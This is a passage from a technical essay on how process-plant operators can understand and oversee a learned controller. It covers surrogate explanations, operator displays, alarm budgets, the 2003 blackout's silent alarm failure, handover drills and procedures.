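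This is the kind of hard case that Bainbridge expected designers to leave to people. If such policies prove reliable, operators will have fewer emergencies to handle. But the emergencies that remain will be stranger, and operators will have had even less practice.

### When the surrogate is wrong

A policy that acts every 15 minutes makes 96 decisions a day. A surrogate that agrees with it 95% of the time therefore gives the wrong action about five times a day, or 1,750 times a year.

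These errors may also be concentrated in unusual states. Suppose 4% of the states are unusual and the tree agrees with the policy in 98% of the normal ones. For the overall agreement to be 95%, its agreement in the unusual states, a, must satisfy

0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × a = 0.95, so a = 0.23

An operator who learned the policy's behaviour from this tree would be right almost all the time on ordinary days but wrong in about three out of four unusual states. This happens because the fitting method minimises the average error, to which unusual states contribute little. Bezold and colleagues likewise note that surrogates may work well only where training data are plentiful.

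A bigger tree can follow the policy more closely but is harder to read. Three levels of questions give at most eight outcomes, while ten levels can give 1,024. Instead of enlarging the tree, engineers can give unusual states more weight when fitting it, and they should report the agreement for those states separately. The size of the errors matters too, since being one point off on the valve opening is much less harmful than moving the valve the wrong way.

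The plant's computer can also run the tree alongside the policy and warn operators whenever the two disagree. The warning is easy to add because both use the same measurements. Operators would then know when to stop relying on the tree, although the warning would not explain the policy's action.

The owner could also let the tree control the plant and retire the network. The explanation would then be the controller, so the two could not disagree. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that if operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods they can follow, even if others are technically better. If the network saved 4% of the energy and the tree saved 3%, many owners might reasonably accept the difference. Engineers would have to test the tree in closed loop first, since small errors that are harmless in an explanation can build up when the tree controls the valve.

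### Comparing the action with an alternative

Operators surprised by an action often want to know why the policy did not do what they expected. Suppose the tower's level is 54% and rising. The operator expects the policy to open the valve to 44%, but the policy opens it to 48%. A useful explanation might be that the level would reach 58% in ten minutes with the valve at 44%, but only 55% at 48%.

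This comparison requires a prediction, so it is only as reliable as the simulator used to make it. At Darmstadt, a simulator that was accurate on daily totals still seems to have misled the policy, and it could mislead an operator in the same way. Software can avoid predictions by changing the policy's inputs until its action changes. It might find that the policy would have chosen 44% if the inflow had been 5% lower. This is certain, because the software ran the policy with the lower inflow. But it does not show that 48% is a good choice, and the changed inputs may be a combination that never occurs at the plant.

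This kind of comparison would probably have helped the operators of the paper machine described earlier. Their predictive controller let one moisture value fall below its target because this brought another closer to its target. A forecast of both moistures with and without the move would have made that trade-off clear, which a list of the most important inputs would not have done.

### Approving a controller and handling an upset

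Engineers deciding whether to approve a policy want to know whether it relies on sensible measurements and where it might go wrong, and they can study thousands of states to find out. An operator handling an upset has only one state to understand and little time.

| Explanation | Use in approving a policy | Use in an upset | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Shows whether the policy relies on sensible inputs | May point to the measurement to check first | Contributions depend on the chosen average |
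| Surrogate model | Gives readable rules to compare with plant practice | Helps only if the operator learned it beforehand | Often wrong in unusual states |
| Comparison with an alternative | Tests the policy on selected hard cases | Answers the operator's own question | The prediction may be wrong |

Reading an explanation also takes time. If the crew in the earlier 20-minute example spends 2 minutes reading an explanation that shortens the diagnosis by only 1 minute, it finishes a minute later. But in the case where confusing behaviour made the crew a minute too late, an explanation that takes 2 minutes to read might cut the diagnosis from 8 minutes to 3. The crew would then finish in time, after 18 minutes. Explanations are therefore most useful for behaviour that operators find confusing, and engineers can ask operators which behaviour that is.

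An explanation can be accurate and still support a bad action. At Texas City, the level reading was falling while the tower filled. A policy connected to that transmitter might have kept the outlet valve closed, and its SHAP values would have correctly identified the falling reading as the main reason. Attribution describes how the policy uses its inputs and does not check whether they are true. The explanation could still have helped an operator if it prompted them to compare the reading with the flows in and out, but an operator who found it reassuring would have been worse off than with no explanation.

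### More trust without better judgement

An explanation can make operators accept more of a policy's good recommendations and more of its bad ones. Suppose a policy in advisory mode makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted | 882 of 980 (90%) | 960 of 980 (98%) |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
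| All recommendations accepted | 89% | 98% |

These explanations raise acceptance, so the plant carries out 78 more good recommendations but also 6 more bad ones. The owner gains overall if a bad recommendation only wastes a little steam, but the explanations have made the plant more dangerous if one could overfill a tower.

The numbers are invented, but people do follow wrong advice from automation, and the 2014 meta-analysis counted such errors as signs of poor situation awareness. Explanations could make this worse by giving operators a plausible reason to agree with wrong advice. Requiring operators to read and confirm each explanation might not help, since people can copy down readings without noticing them. Bezold and colleagues present their analysis as support for trustworthy deployment, and it may well justify an engineer's trust in the policy. But only a test with operators could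 show whether it would help them judge the policy's actions better.

Such a test would insert faults in a simulator and compare operators who see explanations with operators who don't. It should record how many faults each group notices, how quickly, and how often they switch off a policy that is working correctly. If explanations raised the share of faults noticed from 50% to 80%, the test would need about 40 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Few plants have 80 console operators, so several sites would have to take part, or each operator would have to face several faults. Some faults should be like the Texas City transmitter, where the explanation looks sensible but the action is wrong.

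## How should displays, alarms and training be designed for a learned controller?

During an upset, operators work mostly from their usual screens and alarms, so explanations of a learned controller can help only if they fit in with these. Existing design standards for screens and alarms deal mainly with conventional automation, but much of their advice applies to any system that acts on a plant by itself.

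### What the display standards ask for

ISA-101, published by the International Society of Automation in 2015, is a standard for operator displays in process plants. It covers the life of a display from design to operation, the types of display, and how to arrange them in a hierarchy. It became the basis of an international standard, IEC 63303, *Human machine interfaces for process automation systems* (2024). Neither standard prescribes what a screen should look like. In Control Global's *Advice on implementing ANSI/ISA standards for operator interfaces*, Bonnie Ramey, a control engineer at DuPont, explains that ISA-101 doesn't specify colours, shapes or tools.

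According to SOE, a British engineering society, the display hierarchy has four levels. Level 1 is the overview, operators do their normal running tasks at level 2, level 3 might show detailed piping diagrams, and level 4 is for diagnostics on items such as a single valve. A learned controller would need a place on each level. Level 1 might show the controller's mode and condition as one symbol, level 2 its main screen, level 3 the measurements it uses, and level 4 the policy's version number and the state of the controller's computer.

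The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives much more detailed advice on automation in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700), a checklist that its staff use to review control rooms. The items are not legal requirements, and a reviewer can accept a design that departs from them. According to the 2020 edition, displays should show the automation's current goal, its mode, its progress and the quality of its inputs. Operators should be able to stop the automation and take over, except where it is mandatory or does something people can't do. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) revised the guidelines but did not update the section on automation.

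The NRC's example of a leaking tank shows why an operator needs to see the automation and the equipment together. The automation hides the leak by pumping in more water, much as a policy can hide a blocked outlet. When the level finally falls, the operator must quickly work out whether the automation or the tank has failed. A display showing pump flow next to the water level would reveal the leak much earlier.

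The guidelines also call for the automation's display to be part of the operator's main displays and to use the same symbols and abbreviations as they do. A supplier that delivers a policy with its own laptop and colour scheme would not meet these guidelines.

The NRC reviewed its own guidance on automation that changes how it shares work with people. It found the guidance sufficient for monitoring such systems and detecting their failure, but found numerous gaps elsewhere. A learned controller that takes control in steady running and gives it up during startups has some features of such automation, so the guidance may not cover everything its designers need to consider.

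### What operators of predictive controllers were given

Model predictive control is the closest precedent. Guerlain and colleagues used a cognitive task analysis, which is a study of the information and decisions a job requires, to design a decision support system for operators of these controllers. They suggested replacing tables of numbers with visual representations, and observed that the experts who build predictive controllers often overlook how people will use them.

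A table makes simple questions slow to answer. Suppose a controller handles 20 variables, and the table lists the present value, target, low limit and high limit of each. To find the variable closest to a limit, the operator has to compare 40 pairs of numbers. To see which way it is moving, the operator has to remember what the table showed a few minutes ago. A row of bars, each with marked limits and a short trend line, shows both almost at once.

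This kind of study can identify what operators lack, but showing that a new display improves their decisions would require comparing it with the old one, preferably with faults inserted. The difficulty seems to have persisted since the study. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, by Siang, O'Connor and Gopaluni, still describes a gap between progress in control theory and the operational problems of real controllers. Many of these controllers include an optimiser, and engineers and operators often have to interpret its solution themselves.

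### One screen for a learned controller

The table describes a possible level 2 screen for the distillation tower, where the policy again sets the outlet valve once a minute with a PID loop as its fallback. The outlet is slowly clogging. Over the past six hours, the policy has opened the valve from 46% to 62% to keep the level at 50%, while the flow has stayed the same.

| Item | What the screen shows | Mistake it helps to prevent |
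|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | Learned policy, closed loop, since 06:10 | Assuming the PID loop is running |
| Target | Level 50%, no change planned | Taking a deliberate change for a fault |
| Next moves | Valve from 62% to 63% within ten minutes, with the forecast level | Switching off a policy that is working correctly |
| Distance to each limit | Level: 30 points and steady. Valve: 18 points, about 7 hours | Missing a problem that the policy is hiding |
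| Operating envelope | Yellow: outlet flow unusually low for this valve opening | Trusting the policy in unfamiliar conditions |
| Fallback | PID loop ready, would start from 62% | Discovering during an upset that the fallback is off |
| Signs of life | Counters from the policy, its monitor and the alarm system, all running | Taking a frozen screen for a steady plant |

The valve's limit is the most useful item here. The valve has moved 16 points in six hours, or 2.7 points an hour, and the PLC accepts openings up to 80%. At this rate, the policy can hold the level for another 6.75 hours, and the level reading will not reveal the problem before then. The display should also show the limits that operators have entered, so that engineers can see when those limits have become too narrow.

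When a process can change quickly, the distance to the last safe handover may matter more than the distance to the limit. In the earlier example, the fallback has to take over by 64% if the level is rising by 4 points a minute. At 60%, the level is still 20 points (5 minutes) below its 80% limit, but only 4 points (1 minute) below the last safe handover. A screen that showed only the distance to the limit would make the situation look much better than it is.

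Showing the next moves takes extra work because a policy calculates one action at a time. Software can feed the present measurements to the policy, send its action to a simulator, and feed the simulated measurements back to the policy. At one action per minute, repeating this ten times gives ten minutes of moves. The screen should also show the forecast from ten minutes ago beside the current measurements. If the forecast level was 50% and the measured level is 56%, the simulator or a sensor may be wrong, or the plant may have changed, so the operator has reason to doubt the new forecast too.

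The colour code for the operating envelope comes from the NRC guidelines. Green means conditions match those the automation was designed for, yellow means they deviate, and red means operators can no longer rely on the automation. For a learned policy, green can only mean that plant conditions resemble those in training, so "familiar" is a more accurate label than "reliable".

The screen should also show where its numbers come from. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) distinguishes between direct sensor readings and values derived from other sensors. Comparing the two can expose a bad transmitter like the one at Texas City. If each percentage point of level represents 1 cubic metre of liquid, and inflow exceeds outflow by 10 cubic metres an hour, the level must rise by 10 points an hour, whatever the transmitter shows. But a faulty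 flow meter would distort the calculated level, so the operator needs to be able to see the individual readings.

According to the NRC, setup errors have caused many automation failures, and software should check entries for slips such as a misplaced decimal point. If an operator enters a level target of 5.0% instead of 50%, the screen could require confirmation before the policy starts to drain the tower.

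The guidelines call for one notice before an automatic mode change and another when it happens. This is possible for a change planned for a startup, but not for a handover five seconds after the policy's computer stops. In that case, the screen should immediately show what has changed and what the operator now has to do.

### An alarm budget

An alarm interrupts the operator, whereas a screen helps only when someone is looking at it. Three publications set out accepted practice for alarms in process plants: ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 (second edition, IEC 2022), and Publication 191 from EEMUA (2024), an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, which draws on two of them, explains that an alarm indicates a problem requiring operator action, so a notification that requires no action is not an alarm, even if it makes a sound.

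According to the magazine Chemical Engineering, all three publications set the long-term maximum an operator can manage at an average of 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system maker Emerson, lists a typical target of one or two every ten minutes and calls for action above three. These limits come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees, so they are not precise measurements of what people can do.

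An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering notes that operators can perhaps respond to ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple. Many chemical plants have thousands of alarms a day.

A careful owner might budget for one alarm every ten minutes, which is 144 a day. Suppose the developers of a learned controller add 20 uncertainty alarms, one for each measurement or prediction, and each goes off three times a day. Their share of the budget is

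20 × 3 / 144 = 60 / 144, or 42%

The controller's alarms would make up 21% of the maximum of 288 a day. One controller would thus use between a fifth and two fifths of an operator's capacity for alarms, often to signal uncertainty about something the operator can't change.

The average also doesn't show when the alarms occur. A heatwave or a new feedstock can make many measurements unfamiliar at once. If all 20 alarms go off together three times a day, the operator gets three floods, and 2.1% of the day's 144 ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. Emerson's target is less than 1%. The floods would also come when conditions differ most from those in the policy's training data and the operator most needs to concentrate.

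The plant can avoid this by combining the 20 signals into the single green, yellow or red indicator on the screen. The indicator should have different thresholds for rising and falling uncertainty, as the definition of an alarm flood does for alarm rates. For example, it could turn yellow when an uncertainty score rises above 0.8 and return to green only when the score falls below 0.6, so that it doesn't flicker when the score hovers around 0.8.

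An event should then become an alarm only if the operator has to do something about it and has time to do so.

| Event | What the operator has to do | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions become somewhat unfamiliar | Nothing yet | Yellow indicator |
| One sensor fails and the policy can work without it | Nothing | Message to maintenance |
| The fallback takes over and holds the plant steady | Check the plant and call an engineer | Low-priority alarm |
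| The fallback becomes unavailable while the policy is in control | Restore it or prepare to take over | Medium-priority alarm |
| The policy's monitor stops | Switch to the fallback | Medium-priority alarm |
| The policy stops and the fallback doesn't take over | Control the valve by hand now | High-priority alarm |

Sending a message to maintenance follows the NRC report's recommendation to grade alerts by how urgently someone has to act and route each to the right people. The report also recommends an alarm whenever part of the control system fails to do its job. An alarm after a handover is consistent with the rule that every alarm needs an action, because even a smooth handover may have followed a fault in the plant, and the operator needs to check for one.

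With 24 handovers a year, the low-priority alarm would go off about twice a month, whereas the 20 separate uncertainty alarms would have gone off 21,900 times a year. Frequent alarms add to operators' workload, and operators soon stop treating an alarm as urgent if they hear it several times a day without having to act.

An operator who is busy with another unit may not see a combined indicator turn yellow. If a certain kind of uncertainty regularly comes before trouble that the operator can prevent, it should therefore have its own alarm. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* similarly says that the goal is to give operators the most critical information for the situation, not to reach an optimal number of alarms.

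How early an alarm must sound depends partly on how well operators understand the controller. In the earlier 20-minute example, the crew needs 11 minutes from the alarm until the level stops rising, so the alarm must sound at least 5.5 points before the limit. If confusing behaviour adds 4 minutes to the diagnosis, the margin must be at least 7.5 points. An earlier alarm is closer to normal operation and will go off needlessly more often, so a controller that is hard to understand uses up more of the alarm budget.

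### The alarms that stopped in August 2003

All of this assumes that the alarms work. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). Some parts of the United States did not get power back for two days.

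On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed without any sign. While it was down, three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, The Register (2004) reported. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and didn't begin to suspect the alarm software for more than 90 minutes. The blackout began a few minutes after 16:00.

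Besides the alarm failure, investigators blamed poor tree-cutting, an inadequate understanding of the system, and weak support from the organisations overseeing the wider grid, according to BTW Media. But the operators had lost the tool they relied on to notice trouble. The data system was still collecting and sending much valid data, so they could have watched the grid by other means if they had known the alarms had failed.

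NERC partly blames the operators for not recognising the failure. Whether silence should make an operator suspicious depends on how many alarms are normal. If alarms arrive at random and average one every ten minutes, 90 minutes should bring nine, and the chance of none is

e^(−9) = 0.0001, or about 1 in 8,000

If alarms average one an hour, the chance of 90 minutes without one is e^(−1.5), or 22%. Operators would see such silences often and have no reason to worry. Reducing needless alarms therefore makes it harder to notice when the alarm system has failed. Failure is also harder to notice in a learned controller that seldom needs attention. In both cases, the plant needs a positive sign that the system is working.

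The NRC suggests showing the date and time, since a stopped clock reveals a frozen screen. But the clock has to depend on the part that might fail. A clock in the screen's own computer keeps running when the policy's computer crashes. At FirstEnergy, a counter driven by the incoming data would probably have kept running too, because the data system had not failed.

For a learned controller, the policy, its monitor and the alarm system should each send a counter to the PLC, which can sound a buzzer if any of them stops. The buzzer must not depend on the alarm software. A counter shows only that a program is running, so the PLC could also test the whole chain once an hour by sending the alarm system a false measurement on a dedicated test channel and checking that the right alarm comes out. A failure would then go unnoticed for an hour at most. Software should check the result, because showing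 the operator 24 test alarms a day would use 17% of their alarm budget.

Operators should also be able to check the control system themselves. The NRC report recommends letting them request a test that does not disturb the plant. For a policy, the test could run it on stored measurements and compare its action with the action recorded for them. The test would detect a corrupted or wrongly installed network, but not a policy that has learned the wrong action.

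### Practising the handover

Even with a good display, operators need training for a job they rarely do. After the 2003 blackout, the task force recommended better training and certification for grid operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). For process plants, IEC 63303 sets requirements and recommendations for designing and using displays, and it includes a clause on training.

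In a handover drill, a simulator models the tower and runs the same version of the policy as the plant. The instructor inserts a fault and records when the operator notices it, what the operator thinks is wrong, and whether the level stays within its limits. Some drills should begin with a clear alarm, and others should have no alarm, for instance because the alarm system has stopped or the level transmitter is drifting. A few should contain no fault, only an unusual but correct move by the policy, so that operators don't learn to switch the policy off whenever something looks odd.

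Drills can also test the assumption that operators fail about one time in ten. As with startups, showing a lower rate with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row. A plant with 12 console operators, each doing one drill a quarter, would produce 48 results a year. These results would probably be better than real performance, because operators in a simulator expect something to go wrong. Engineers need to update the simulator every time they retrain the controller, or operators will be practising with a policy that no longer runs the plant.

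Simulators can't fully replace practice on the plant, because they contain errors and mistakes made in them have no consequences. The owner can therefore schedule periods when the policy is off and the crew runs the process. If each of four crews does this for four hours a month, the policy is off for 192 hours a year, which lowers its service factor by 2.2 percentage points.

If the policy saves €500 a day compared with the PID fallback, eight days a year on the fallback cost €4,000, out of total annual savings of €182,500. If the crews move the valve by hand on those days, at a further €1,000 a day in steam and off-target product, the total is €12,000, about 7% of the savings. In return, each crew takes control 12 times a year instead of waiting years for a failure.

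Practice on the plant also adds risk. The sessions add 48 handovers a year to the 24 that would happen anyway. If each one fails with a probability of 0.001, the chance of at least one failed handover in a year rises from 2.4% to about 7%. The added risk should be lower than this when handovers are planned for calm conditions, because the crew is ready and can put the policy back. The owner should still cancel a session if the plant is unsteady or the fallback is not working.

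Whether manual running is worth this depends on what operators must do after the handover. If a PID loop takes over the valve, they mainly need to practise supervising it and changing its setpoints, so a few sessions on the plant may be enough. At Yokkaichi, where operators would have to adjust the valves by hand, a four-hour session would give them 16 rounds of useful practice. Power grid operators can't practise by letting the frequency fall, so nearly all their training has to take place in a simulator. There appears to be little evidence on how often operators need to practise, so a plant should use its drill results to adjust the interval between sessions.

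### Written procedures

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy had no procedures to ensure that its operators always knew whether their monitoring tools were working. According to NERC, no specific procedure required the company to tell the regional grid coordinator when it lost a critical function. A warning would have put the coordinator and neighbouring companies on alert.

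The NRC guidelines call for procedures that cover the automation's failure as well as its normal use. NRC's *NUREG-0711*, which its staff use to review an applicant's whole human-factors programme, treats procedures and training as separate elements from the design of the displays, so a good screen doesn't excuse an applicant from writing them. For the tower, the procedure for a lost monitor or alarm system could fit on one page:

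1. Switch to the PID fallback and check on the screen that it is in control.
2. Compare the level reading with the flows in and out.
3. Assign one person to read the main measurements every ten minutes.
4. Tell the shift supervisor and the neighbouring units that the alarms are not working.
5. Return control to the policy only after an engineer has recorded the cause and a test alarm has come through.

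The third step takes a person away from other work, perhaps for hours. A plant that has only one operator on the night shift can't follow the procedure without calling someone in, so the owner should test it with the smallest crew that will ever have to use it.
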